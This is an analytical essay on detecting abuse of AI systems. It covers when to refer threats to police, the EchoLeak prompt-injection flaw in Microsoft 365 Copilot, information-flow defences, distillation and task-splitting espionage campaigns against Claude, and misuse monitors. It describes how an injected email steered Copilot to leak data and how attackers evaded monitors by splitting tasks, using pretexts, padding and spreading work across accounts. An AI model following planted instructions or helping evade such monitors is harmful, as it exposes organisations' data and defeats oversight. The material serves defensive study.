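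The most disputed question in this case is how likely a referral was to prevent the attack. The police had already visited the family's home several times over Van Rootselaar's mental health. They had also seized guns there and later returned them to their owner. A relative told The Globe and Mail that the guns were returned about a month before the attack. A call in June 2025 might have reached officers while they still held those guns, and would have told them something they didn't know. Neither the chats nor the police history was conclusive alone, and nobody had both. But the police said in February that they had never seized the main weapon used at the school, although a court filing in November reportedly claims otherwise. British Columbia's "one telephone call" might have prevented the attack, but the province will have trouble proving that it would have.

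### Estimating the probability

Nobody can look at one account and say whether the chance of an attack is 0.1% or 0.01%, but it is easier to estimate how often a class of accounts leads to an attack.

Suppose that one person in 40 million commits an attack like this each year, which would be about one a year in Canada. A warning sign raises that probability to 1 in 1,300, the middle value in the table, only if it is about 30,000 times as common among future attackers as among everyone else. If half of future attackers describe themselves carrying out a shooting at a real place, the sign is that strong only if no more than 1 in 60,000 other users write the same kind of thing. Among 500 million users, that is about 8,000 people a year.

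OpenAI can count them. At these costs, a referral easily passes the test if there are 800 and fails badly if there are 800,000. Neither O'Leary's letter nor the April statement gives a figure. The share of attackers who show the sign is harder to find, but investigators could estimate it by examining the chat histories of known attackers.

Checking the estimate against outcomes would take years. If none of *n* people in a class later carries out an attack, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 1,300 would require tracking about 4,000 people and seeing no attacks. A company that bans users doesn't normally learn what they do next, and a successful referral prevents the attack that would have shown the referral was right. The company would therefore need the police to report what they found.

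The reviewers' disagreement is some evidence too. They see flagged accounts regularly, so an account that leads several of them to argue for calling the police is probably far more dangerous than the average flagged account. With a threshold near 0.1%, serious support among staff may be enough to justify calling. But the decision looks easier in hindsight than it was, because OpenAI's staff may have had the same argument about many other users who never hurt anyone, and those cases don't make the news.

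### Costs the rule leaves out

The rule treats each referral separately, but referrals affect one another. Police forces could probably handle 8,000 a year worldwide. If every chatbot company sent hundreds of thousands, officers would learn to skim the referrals, as security analysts do with noisy alerts, and *q* would fall for every case. Users' loss of trust also comes from the policy as a whole, so it isn't counted in the harm from any single call.

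Most of the harm from a wrong decision also falls on people outside the company. A false referral harms an innocent user, and a missed one harms strangers. Before Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI faced few consequences for staying silent. Now that it faces 38 lawsuits over one decision, its lawyers may prefer to report too much. A company that considers only the consequences for itself could set its reporting threshold higher or lower than is best for everyone.

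The strongest objection is that the calculation can override a person's rights. Canadian police have needed "reasonable grounds to believe" to get the name behind an account, and the Justice Centre criticises Bill C-22 for lowering that standard. A 0.1% chance falls far short of it. If the company volunteers the name, the police get it without meeting the test a court would have applied. This is a good reason to limit how the police respond to a weak referral. An officer could check the name against police records and visit only if they add to the concern. That would do far less harm than sending armed officers to every address, and in Van Rootselaar's case the records would have shown a great deal. A company can ask for this response but can't guarantee it, since the police decide how to act.

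### When one event is enough

US law takes the opposite approach to sexual abuse images of children. An online provider that learns of apparent abuse material must report it as soon as reasonably possible to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. A single image triggers this duty, and the provider doesn't have to judge whether anyone is in immediate danger. If the facts suggest only that an offence involving such material may be planned or imminent, the provider may report it but doesn't have to. Providers don't have to search for the material, but those that know of it and deliberately fail to report it face large fines.

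This works without a test of imminence because the image is itself evidence of a crime. The reviewer has to recognise what is in a file, whereas a reviewer of violent conversations has to predict what someone will do. Software can also match known images by their digital fingerprints with very few errors, but no equivalent exists for a threat phrased in someone's own words.

Under mandatory reporting, OpenAI sent the centre 75,027 reports in the first half of 2025, up from 947 in the first half of 2024. More users, new ways to upload images and better detection could all have contributed, so the rise doesn't show that abuse grew at the same rate. The centre received 20.5 million reports from all sources in 2024, far more than police could investigate individually.

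Errors still happen. The New York Times reported in 2022 that Google had flagged a father in San Francisco who photographed his young son's infection for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google refused to restore his account. Providers face penalties for failing to report and have broad legal protection when they do, so they have good reason to report doubtful cases. A duty to report violent conversations would probably create the same incentive, and police would have to assess a stranger's words without an image to check.

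## Abuse in a single event: the EchoLeak flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot

A single abuse image justifies a report because a reviewer can recognise it on sight. An attacker could also exploit EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, with a single email, but that email looked like ordinary business mail.

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions using their company's data. When someone asks about a project, it searches their mailbox, files and chat history and passes the relevant parts to a language model. Only employees can use it, but in January 2025 Aim Labs, the research arm of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could steal data through it by sending an employee one email. The flaw's official identifier is CVE-2025-32711.

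### Two boundaries

Ravia (2025) describes the attack in *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, written for Aim Labs. The attacker's email to an employee contains instructions that Copilot will follow. Nothing happens until the employee asks a question that leads Copilot to retrieve the email. The model then reads it alongside internal documents and writes an answer that makes the employee's software send internal data to the attacker's server. The employee doesn't have to click anything.

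Data crossed two trust boundaries. First, text from outside the company reached a model that was also working with internal documents, and the model followed the instructions in it. Then internal data went to a server the company didn't control. Either crossing alone is much less serious. A stranger's text might spoil a summary, and Copilot is meant to give employees internal data.

The attack could expose anything in Copilot's context at the time, including the chat history and any files or messages it had retrieved. Microsoft had put filters at both boundaries, including a classifier for planted instructions, but Aim Labs got past all of them.

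Reddy and Gujral (2025) call EchoLeak the first known case of prompt injection causing concrete data theft from an AI product in real use. Willison (2025) describes it as an extended version of attacks already seen in a dozen products. Willison seems right about the technique, but this theft was new in that it didn't depend on the user clicking a link, so training staff to be careful wouldn't have helped.

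### The fix and the harm

Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft and Aim Labs both published the flaw on 11 June. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), an entry in a Spanish government vulnerability database, gives it a severity of 9.3 out of 10.

According to Reddy and Gujral, Microsoft now removes some types of links and embedded images from outside messages before Copilot reads them. It also reportedly added options to keep outside messages out of Copilot's answers in certain contexts. The second change is stronger because it closes the inward boundary, but Copilot will then ignore some mail that the employee needs. That July, Microsoft (2025) described its wider defences, including fixed blocks on "known data exfiltration methods". Such blocks reliably stop the methods they cover, but they didn't cover the one EchoLeak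 used until Aim Labs reported it.

No customer is known to have been harmed, and Ravia writes that Microsoft confirmed this. Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* quotes a Microsoft spokesman who thanked Aim Labs for reporting the flaw "so it could be addressed before our customers were impacted". Neither account explains how Microsoft checked. Customers would have struggled to check, because an affected employee would have seen little more than an ordinary answer. It is also unclear whether customers could have protected themselves. Aim Security's co-founder told reporters that Copilot's default configuration had exposed most organisations, which suggests that other settings were safer. But Ravia says that no setting could have prevented the attack.

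Researchers found EchoLeak by looking for it, without any alert. A similar flaw followed a year later. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on 4 June, says an unauthorised attacker could use command injection to make Copilot disclose information over a network. The official description of EchoLeak is almost identical. Microsoft's one-sentence description of the later flaw doesn't say whether a single message was enough, and there is no public sign that an alert caught it either.

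### The four conditions against one email

Microsoft's published rule for Azure chatbots triggers after three injection alerts from one address in a day. It would not have triggered on the EchoLeak email, because the classifier missed the email and produced no alerts. A better classifier would have produced one alert each time Copilot retrieved the email, but the first retrieval was enough to leak data. Counting alerts by sender could expose an attacker who emails 200 employees, though probably only after the first theft.

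A combination rule needs a second signal, and the likely ones here are too common to add much to the risk score. Suppose a company has one detector for mail from new senders and another for Copilot opening a confidential file. Each gives a score of 0.5 and fires 500 times a day. Under Canale's formula, each signal has a weight of 0.5/(1 + 500/10), or about 0.01, so the two together raise the employee's risk to 0.02, while an alert needs 0.7. A connection to a server that nobody in the company had contacted before would be far more useful. If such connections were rare and the company could see them, one could raise an alert alone, and combining it with the other signals would add nothing.

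A boundary rule can raise an alert on the first event if the team picks the right boundary. A rule that alerts when something leaves the company after Copilot has read both outside mail and internal data would have caught EchoLeak. It should also raise few alerts in normal use, because answering a question doesn't usually involve sending anything out. Alerting whenever Copilot reads outside mail would be useless, since employees ask it to summarise their inboxes all day. Microsoft's filters examined the links and images in Copilot's answer but didn't connect them to the outside email that had caused them.

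A consequence rule works only if sensitive data can be identified. It can detect a file marked confidential, but it may miss a salary mentioned in a chat message. Sensitivity alone is also a poor reason to alert here, because employees use Copilot on confidential documents every day. The score of 9.3 wouldn't have helped, because it was given to the flaw after months of investigation. At the time, an alert for a planted instruction would have had only its rule's preset severity.

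### Tracking data with labels

The right boundary rule needs a record of where data came from and where it is going, which information-flow control provides. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods for AI agents, traces the idea to 1970s computer security research. At Microsoft, Costa, Köpf and colleagues adapted it into a system called FIDES, described in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025).

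Every piece of data carries two labels. One records whether it is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two pieces, the result is untrusted if either piece was, and only people who may read both may read the result:

readers(x and y together) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

If Ana, Ben and Carl may read one file and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

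Before the agent calls a tool, the software checks the labels against two rules. The trusted-action rule allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it came from trusted data. The permitted-flow rule allows data to go out only if every recipient is on the data's list of permitted readers. For tools that send data, *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) requires the call to satisfy only one of the two rules. A user can therefore tell the agent to send a secret to an outsider, but an attacker can't make it do so by planting an instruction.

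In EchoLeak the labels would have developed as follows.

| Data | Trusted? | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's question | Yes | Anyone |
| Attacker's email | No | Attacker and employee |
| Internal file | Yes | Project team, including the employee |
| Copilot's answer, based on all three | No | Employee only |

Sending any part of that answer to the attacker's server breaks both rules, so the software can block it and raise an alert on the first event, without having to recognise the email as an attack. Claude Code's classifier assesses actions by what they look like, so an attacker may find wording that gets past it, but wording can't change a label that records where the text came from.

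FIDES, as Costa and colleagues tested it, would probably have missed EchoLeak. They assumed that showing the user an answer was harmless and checked the rules only before tool calls, but EchoLeak leaked data through the answer itself. They say the checks can also cover answers when that assumption is wrong. Any team whose chat window can load external content should add those checks.

Labels also miss information that leaks through the agent's choices. If an agent reads a secret merger plan and then books flights to the other company's city, it has revealed something about the plan without copying any of its text. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would mean forbidding almost any outside action after the agent had read a secret. If a planted instruction only makes a summary wrong, nothing crosses the outward boundary, so a check there would miss it.

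### What FIDES costs

With simple labelling, everything an agent does after reading one outside email counts as untrusted, so it can do very little. FIDES reduces this problem by hiding outside text from the model that plans the work. The planner receives only a name such as "email 1", which it can pass to a tool or to a second model that has no tools and can summarise the contents. If the plan depends on whether an email asks for a meeting, the system can restrict the second model to answering yes or no, so the answer can't contain a stranger's instructions.

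Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 office, travel, banking and messaging tasks and 36 attacks that can be planted in them. They used GPT-4o, a 2024 model. The completion rates below are simple averages of their results for the four kinds of task.

| Design | Successful attacks | Tasks completed with no attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 152 | 84% |
| Ordinary agent with labels and rules | 0 | 42% |
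| FIDES with the rules switched off | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES with labels and rules | 0 | 50% |

The researchers arrived at the zeros after a manual review. The benchmark's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with its rules on, but the researchers excluded them for reasons such as the rules having blocked the action or deliberately allowed it.

The rules stop the attacks, and hiding the text recovers only some of the tasks that the rules prevent. With its rules on, FIDES completes 34 percentage points fewer tasks than an undefended agent. According to the paper's introduction, hiding text reduces task completion by only 6.3% when the rules are off, but the GPT-4o results show a drop of 23.7 points. The smaller figure may come from OpenAI's o1, a stronger model that used the hidden variables better. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, compared with 41% with GPT-4o.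 Some of the losses are intentional, because several banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules forbid.

A team that only wants alerts could skip the hiding and let the agent continue when it breaks a rule. The rules would then stop no tasks, but many of the blocks that stopped tasks in this test would become false alerts, and the team would learn of a theft like EchoLeak only after the data was gone.

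### CaMeL and its price

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind released in 2025, separates the work more strictly. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), one model writes a plan from the user's request alone, and a second model without tools handles outside data. A separate program carries out the plan, tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before each tool call. The plan is a short Python program, according to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), which extends the design to several agents working together.

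Outside text can't change a plan that the first model has already written. But CaMeL can't handle a task such as "do whatever Maria's email asks", because the plan would have to depend on the email. Sources differ on the overall loss in task performance. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* calls CaMeL's performance comparable to an undefended agent's, while Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo for systems of this kind, including CaMeL and FIDES.

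CaMeL is also slow. *AttriGuard* (2026) measured it on AgentDojo tasks under attack. With a Gemini model, the average task took 165 seconds, compared with 11 for an undefended agent, and used more than ten times as many input tokens, the units of text that providers charge for. With a Llama model, it took 105 seconds instead of 14 and used about four times as many tokens. The paper is not a neutral source, because it proposes a rival defence that takes 32 to 41 seconds, but a gap this large is unlikely to be an artefact of the testing.

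FIDES cost more than CaMeL on a different kind of work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) tested both systems on 17 tasks in which an agent operates a computer through its screen. Five attempts at each task cost $5.40 in total with CaMeL and $76.07 with FIDES, or about 32 cents and $4.47 a task. The paper builds on CaMeL, so the comparison may favour CaMeL. A company considering either system should measure the cost on its own tasks first.

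### Fewer approvals, fewer false alarms

Kolluri and colleagues argue that counting lost tasks undervalues these systems, because companies already make agents ask a person before doing anything consequential. If the labels show that an action is safe, nobody has to approve it. Their system, PRUDENTIA, builds on FIDES and tells the planner the rules so it can take them into account. It can also ask the user to vouch for outside data. If a trusted colleague emails a list of ten jobs, the user approves the email once instead of approving ten actions.

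They counted the approvals each design needed on AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini model.

| Design | Approvals across the 97 tasks | Tasks completed without any |
|---|---|---|
| Approve every consequential action | 48 | 24% |
| Ordinary agent with labels | 32 | 36% |
| FIDES | 19 | 50% |
| PRUDENTIA | about 17 | 59% |

These runs contained no attacks, so to a security team every approval request would be a false alarm. FIDES produced about one for every five tasks. With 10,000 tasks a day, it would produce 1,900 false alarms, and PRUDENTIA would still produce about 1,700. The true numbers would be higher, because the count leaves out tasks the agent failed, and in many of those it kept repeating blocked actions. A security team couldn't read all these requests, so they should go to the user who gave the agent the task.

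The security results are based on the assumption that this user rejects every malicious action, which is optimistic given how rarely Anthropic's paid testers refused dangerous commands. Vouching also makes a mistake more serious, because a user who vouches for a malicious email removes the protection against all the actions requested in it.

Microsoft added FIDES to its software for building agents as an experimental feature in May 2026, according to its *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026). FIDES records the labels and decisions for each tool call, which a security team could turn into alerts. But it treats unlabelled tools as trusted and public. If a developer forgets to label the tool that reads email, FIDES will treat a stranger's message as trusted data and the trusted-action rule won't fire. Microsoft is asking developers whether unlabelled tools should count as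 untrusted instead. They should, because a forgotten label would then cause false alarms that somebody would notice, rather than a gap that raises no alarm.

False alarms are common in FIDES partly because it treats everything the planner has read as an influence on what it does next. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tries to work out whether outside text actually affected an action. In 140 harmless scenarios where it hadn't, FIDES raised 94 false alarms and NeuroTaint raised one. NeuroTaint also found 37 of 40 cases in which outside text had steered the agent's choices, compared with 17 for FIDES. But in another 14 scenarios, where harmless sources covered overlapping topics, NeuroTaint raised false alarms in all 14 and FIDES in 9. NeuroTaint's developers ran this comparison on their own benchmark. An estimate of influence also gives a weaker guarantee than a strict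 label, because an attacker may find ways to disguise the influence.

### The Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) offers a much cheaper test, which doesn't require tracking data from step to step. It considers whether an agent can

- process untrustworthy input,
- reach sensitive systems or private data, and
- change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent should have no more than two of these abilities within one session. If it needs all three, a person or some other reliable check should supervise it. Meta based the rule partly on what Willison calls the "lethal trifecta", a similar combination of private data, untrusted text and a way to send data out.

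EchoLeak shows a weakness in applying this rule to a design on paper. Copilot read outside mail and private data but couldn't send email by itself, so a designer might well have counted two abilities and approved it. The flaw supplied the third, so designers have to count everything the surrounding software can do, including what a chat window does when it displays an answer. Meta itself warns that systems that satisfy the rule can still fail.

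A security team can also use the rule as a gate by alerting on any run in which all three things actually happen. Suppose a company's agents make 10,000 runs a day. Of these, 60% read outside content, 1% touch secrets and 5% send data out. If these are independent, the expected number of runs with all three is

10,000 × 0.6 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 3

An attack like EchoLeak always involves all three conditions. If the software records them correctly, the gate passes every such attack and 0.03% of harmless runs. Passing the gate multiplies the odds that a run is an attack by about 3,300, compared with 40 for the gate in the opening example. If one attack happens each month, the team reads about 90 false alerts for each real one. At ten minutes per alert, the false alerts take 15 hours, which is a small amount of work for catching the theft of confidential files.

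Assuming independence is optimistic, because agents often handle secrets in order to send someone a result. If 50% of the runs that handle secrets also send data out, rather than 5%, the gate produces 30 alerts a day and five hours of work, which is still manageable.

The gate fails for an agent that answers customers' mail from private records. Every run reads a stranger's message, looks up private data and sends a reply, so all 10,000 runs would raise an alert, and an alert would not change the odds that a run is an attack. Even if this agent accounts for only 200 of the company's runs, analysts will spend 33 hours a day on its alerts. They could exempt the agent, but strangers can reach it more easily than any other.

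Listing who may read each record can make the boundary useful again. Suppose only the company's staff and customer A may read A's record. A reply to A that uses the record is allowed, even if A's email contained planted instructions, because A learns nothing new. If the instructions cause the agent to include customer B's record, only staff may read the combined text, and sending it to A raises an alert the first time it happens.

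This creates some false alarms of its own. An agent that searches for a common surname may read several customers' records before it finds the right one. If that happens in 2% of 10,000 daily runs, the team is back to 200 alerts a day. Storing each record in a separate variable, as FIDES does, should remove most of these alerts, because only the records that go into the reply would count. The software also needs confirmation that the email really came from A, which mail servers can often provide.

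Refunds are harder because the request always comes from a customer's email, which is untrusted, so the trusted-action rule blocks every refund, including legitimate ones. The company would need to have a person approve each one or set a limit below which it accepts the risk.

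## Abuse spread over many accounts: the distillation campaigns against Claude

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses three Chinese AI laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy the abilities of the company's Claude models. Unlike EchoLeak, which needed one email, the campaigns it describes took more than 16 million exchanges, almost any one of which could have come from an ordinary customer.

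Distillation means sending a stronger model many prompts and training a weaker model to produce similar answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make smaller and cheaper versions. Anthropic objects that the competing laboratories did it to Claude, against Anthropic's terms of service and from a country where Anthropic doesn't sell access.

A filter for harmful content has nothing to flag in such a campaign. Anthropic's example of a typical prompt asks Claude to act as an expert data analyst and explain its reasoning in full, which is a normal request.

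### The accusation and the average account

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it sought | What tied the accounts to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading of answers, censorship-safe rewrites | Request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, computer use, vision | Request metadata that matched senior staff's public profiles |
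| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use by agents | Request metadata, infrastructure, timing that fitted its public product plans |

The three counts add up to about 16.5 million, consistent with Anthropic's total. Fortune (2026) and TechInformed report the same totals, but both took them from Anthropic, so neither independently confirms the figures. None of the three laboratories had responded publicly when TechInformed published its article. Anthropic says other companies saw the same actors in some cases, but it doesn't name those companies. Anthropic also has a political interest in the story, since it uses the same post to argue for US export controls on chips.

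Sixteen million exchanges over 24,000 accounts is about 670 per account. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted, but over three months that would be about seven a day, which is light use for an office worker. Even if Anthropic had limited every account to 20 exchanges a day, which would have angered many paying customers, the 24,000 accounts could still have sent 480,000 a day and finished in 34 days.

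Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, so they must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, five times the overall average. A limit might have slowed those accounts, but a business that runs Claude inside its own product can easily send that many exchanges in a day.

### What gave the accounts away

Anthropic explains how it identified the laboratories more fully than how it first noticed the accounts. It identified them by matching internet addresses, request metadata (the technical details that accompany a prompt) and signs of shared infrastructure. It describes what linked the accounts to one another only in DeepSeek's case, where they had shared payment methods, coordinated timing and identical patterns of traffic. Anthropic thinks DeepSeek was spreading the work across accounts to get more done and avoid detection.

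Anthropic also describes a more general pattern, in which hundreds of accounts send variations of one prompt tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow ability. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. A simultaneous switch could help link accounts, although ordinary customers also rush to try new models.

None of these traits is strong evidence of abuse on its own. Colleagues share a company card, scheduled jobs start on the hour, and every user of one app may send the same template prompt. Anthropic was in effect applying a combination gate to a group of accounts instead of a single account.

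The laboratories reached Claude through resellers, which made the accounts harder to group. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Banning one account achieved little because another replaced it. A single account's history might also contain requests from several unrelated customers, so even a careful reader might have found no coherent pattern in it.

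Anthropic says it has since built tools to detect coordinated accounts and tightened its checks on education, security-research and start-up accounts, which fraudsters used most. It does not report the tools' precision or recall.

### An espionage campaign cut into small tasks

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes how a group it calls GTG-1002 hid its attacks mainly by dividing up the work. The group used Claude Code to attack about 30 companies and government agencies and broke into a handful of them. Its software split each intrusion into technical jobs, such as scanning for weaknesses or testing a password, and gave them to separate Claude agents. Each job looked legitimate by itself. The operators also told Claude that they worked for security firms and were testing defences.

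Anthropic detected the operation in mid-September 2025 because of "the sustained nature of the attack". Repetition therefore exposed the group, but only after some intrusions had succeeded. Anthropic spent the next ten days working out the extent of the operation and banned accounts as it found them.

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) states that Anthropic identified the misuse by joining evidence from separate sessions, but Anthropic's report doesn't include this claim. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) is more careful and notes that Anthropic never specified how the group divided its activity among accounts. The case is good evidence that split-up tasks can get past checks on single requests, but weak evidence for any particular way of linking accounts.

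Other details are uncertain too. Anthropic first said Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this a day later to thousands of requests, often several per second. A company running a few coding agents at once could reach the corrected rate, so speed alone would be a poor reason to escalate. Anthropic is highly confident that the Chinese state sponsored the group, while MITRE, a US non-profit that catalogues attacks, calls it a "likely China nexus" actor. Anthropic's report includes no internet addresses or other technical traces that would let outsiders check.

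### Following a whole conversation

The narrowest remedy is to give the monitor a memory of the conversation. *NEXUS* (2026) compares a monitor with and without memory on 120 agent sessions. In one session, the agent sees something sensitive in the first step and makes an ordinary network request two steps later. The monitor without memory allows the request because it breaks no rule. The monitor with memory keeps a list of sensitive items the agent has seen, and flags the request because it could send one of them out.

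The monitor without memory missed every critical step, and the one with memory caught them all. These results are weak evidence of how the monitors would perform on real traffic. No single step in these sessions showed the full pattern, so the monitor without memory could not have detected it, and the monitor with memory had rules for the same kinds of abuse that the sessions contained.

A larger test had less favorable results. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) built about 6,200 conversations, including 582 harmful tasks that a user splits into three to thirteen requests. They measured monitors by AUC, the chance that a monitor scores a random harmful conversation above a random harmless one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. Monitors that judged the agent's actions reached 0.95 on the split-up tasks.

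They then checked whether the first alert came at a useful time, meaning after the agent first commits to something harmful and before it completes the harm. In their running example, at message 25 the agent agrees to send a password-stealing email, and at message 68 it sends the stolen data to the attacker. An alert at message 71 is too late, and one at message 1 would be a guess. All 17 monitor versions they tested timed their alerts poorly on split-up tasks. The researchers also allowed a monitor to flag up to 10% of harmless conversations. In the opening example of 100,000 sessions a day, that would mean up to 10,000 false alerts for 20 abusive sessions.

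### Following one account

An attacker can defeat this kind of monitor by starting a new conversation. *Magnet* (2026) points out that such defences don't track activity over long periods, which security teams have always needed to do against slow attacks.

Brown and colleagues (2025) tested monitors that follow a user across conversations. They first confirmed that single prompts reveal little. An off-the-shelf detector had an AUC of 0.60 on pieces of split-up tasks, compared with 0.71 on jailbreaks. They then tried showing a model each user's most recent prompts, but an attacker could push the harmful ones out of view by adding harmless ones.

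The better design keeps up to 30 of the user's most suspicious prompts, however old, and has a model judge them together. With Llama-3-70B as the judge, AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.86. With a smaller model trained for the job, it rose only from 0.76 to 0.79, so the method depends on a judge that can connect the prompts. Padding with harmless prompts still raised the false-positive rate considerably, probably because anyone who sends 400 prompts will have 30 that look a bit odd.

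### Summarising the summaries

Anthropic's method for reviewing long histories doesn't depend on any single prompt looking suspicious. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company monitors customers who let Claude operate a computer through its screen. One example is a request to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site, or may be running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with fake clicks. A thousand such requests might show which it is, though a single one can't.

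A language model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens, recording what the user wanted and what happened. The original may run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, including images. The model then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern. It rates how harmful the pattern is and cites the interactions that best support its conclusion. If a human reviewer thinks the report indicates abuse, they read the cited interactions and a random sample of others before Anthropic acts against the user.

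The random sample is a sensible precaution, because a model that has misread a user will probably cite the interactions it misread. Staff compared the first-stage summaries with the originals and judged 96% accurate enough and 98% complete enough to show whether the use was harmful. At that rate, about 12 summaries in a report based on 300 interactions would be too inaccurate. These errors hardly matter for a click farm, where the other 288 summaries show the same thing, but one of them could hide a dangerous request. The company therefore runs this method alongside its ordinary classifiers.

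Sumers and colleagues also measured precision and recall for the overall reports but published neither figure. They say the system flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its instructions hadn't specifically mentioned. A counting rule can't do that, because someone has to decide in advance what it counts.

The average distillation account had 670 exchanges, which would fit into two or three such reports. The repetition might have stood out if a laboratory had used the account alone, but if a reseller had mixed in other customers' work, the report would have described what looked like one busy user with unusual interests. Anthropic has a separate system, Clio, that groups similar conversations to find patterns across users.

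### Keeping a running sum

Summaries are expensive, and a team that already has a detector can get more from its flags by adding them up differently. Suppose the detector flags a harmless user 0.2 times a day on average and a slow abuser 0.6 times. If flags arrive independently at a steady rate, the number in a day follows a Poisson distribution. With an average of λ, the chance of three or more is

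1 − e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2)

A rule that requires three flags in a day has a 2.3% chance of catching the abuser on any given day, so it takes 43 days on average to catch them. For a harmless user, the daily chance of triggering the rule is 0.115%, or one false alert per 871 user-days. With 10,000 harmless users, the team would get 11 or 12 false alerts a day.

The rule wastes most of its evidence, because it forgets two flags on Monday before it counts two more on Tuesday. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, a method from factory quality control, remembers them. It keeps one number *S* for each user and updates it every day from that day's flags, *x*:

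S ← max(0, S + x × ln(0.6/0.2) − (0.6 − 0.2))

The amount added is the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the day's flags fit an abuser than a harmless user. A day without flags lowers *S* by 0.4, a day with one raises it by 0.70, and a day with two raises it by 1.80. *S* can't fall below zero, so a user can't use months of good behaviour to offset a later attack. On average, *S* falls by 0.18 a day for a harmless user and rises by 0.26 a day for the abuser.

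The team raises an alert when *S* reaches a threshold *h*. A standard result guarantees an average of at least e^h days between false alerts for a harmless user, so matching the 871 days of the simpler rule requires h = ln(871), or 6.77. The average time to catch the abuser is then approximately

h / 0.26 ≈ 26 days

This approximation divides the distance to the threshold by the average daily rise. It ignores the days when *S* stays at zero and the amount by which the last flag usually carries *S* past the threshold. These errors partly cancel. The 871 days is a cautious minimum, and the true interval is probably several thousand days. The team could therefore lower the threshold and catch the abuser even sooner.

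Much of the gain comes from counting flags over more than one day. A rule that requires twelve flags in a 30-day month would raise a false alert about once in 1,500 user-days and would catch 94% of these abusers within the month if the abuse started on the first day. With the running sum, the start date doesn't matter, and heavier abuse is caught faster. Someone who draws three flags a day reaches the running sum's threshold in two or three days, compared with four under the monthly rule.

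Unlike Canale's risk score, which halves every six hours, *S* loses a fixed amount each day, so evenly spaced flags can keep raising it if they come often enough. If an abuser draws fewer than about 0.36 flags a day, or one every 2.7 days, *S* falls between flags by at least as much as each flag adds, and it behaves much as it does for a harmless user.

The sum also depends on the assumed rates. As with the counting rules, people whose work attracts false flags need their own normal rate instead of 0.2. If an abuser divides the work among enough accounts, no account's sum will rise.

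### Adding up linked accounts

If a team knows which accounts belong together, it can keep one sum for the group. Suppose an abuser runs ten accounts that each draw 0.3 flags a day instead of the usual 0.2. A sum tuned to that small difference would take about 310 days to catch any one of them. Together, the accounts draw three flags a day, while ten harmless users would draw two, so the group's sum reaches the same threshold in about 31 days.

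The provider usually has to guess which accounts belong together. The 2026 paper by Brown and colleagues describes a way to group requests by content. Software turns each request and its context into a list of numbers that represents their meaning, then assigns the request to the nearest cluster of earlier requests from all users. An ordinary monitor also scores each request for suspicion. When the sum of the highest scores in a cluster exceeds a threshold, a language model reads the related requests together and decides whether they form one attack. A few moderately suspicious requests from different accounts can therefore trigger a review.

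To test this, the researchers built an attack in which one model divided a hacking task among agents on separate accounts. An ordinary monitor caught only about 20% of these attacks, though it almost always caught the same kind of task when the attacker split it up within a single conversation. The researchers hid the multi-account attacks in harmless traffic and compared the two monitors.

| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
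|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times the attack traffic | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 times | Clustering | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 100 times | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Clustering | 65.8% | 1.47% |

The clustering monitor is better, but not by enough to solve the problem. For a chatbot with 100,000 sessions a day, refusing 1.47% of harmless conversations would mean about 1,470 wrongful refusals daily. The monitor's advantage also shrinks as harmless traffic grows, and real attacks are far rarer than one conversation in a hundred. An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests, but a real attacker might continue from another account.

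Six testers with full knowledge of the monitor then attacked it for two months. They found that changing file names and vocabulary could spread an attack over several clusters, so the researchers changed the monitor to check related clusters together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks unexpectedly well, because people who developed a jailbreak reused versions of it across accounts.

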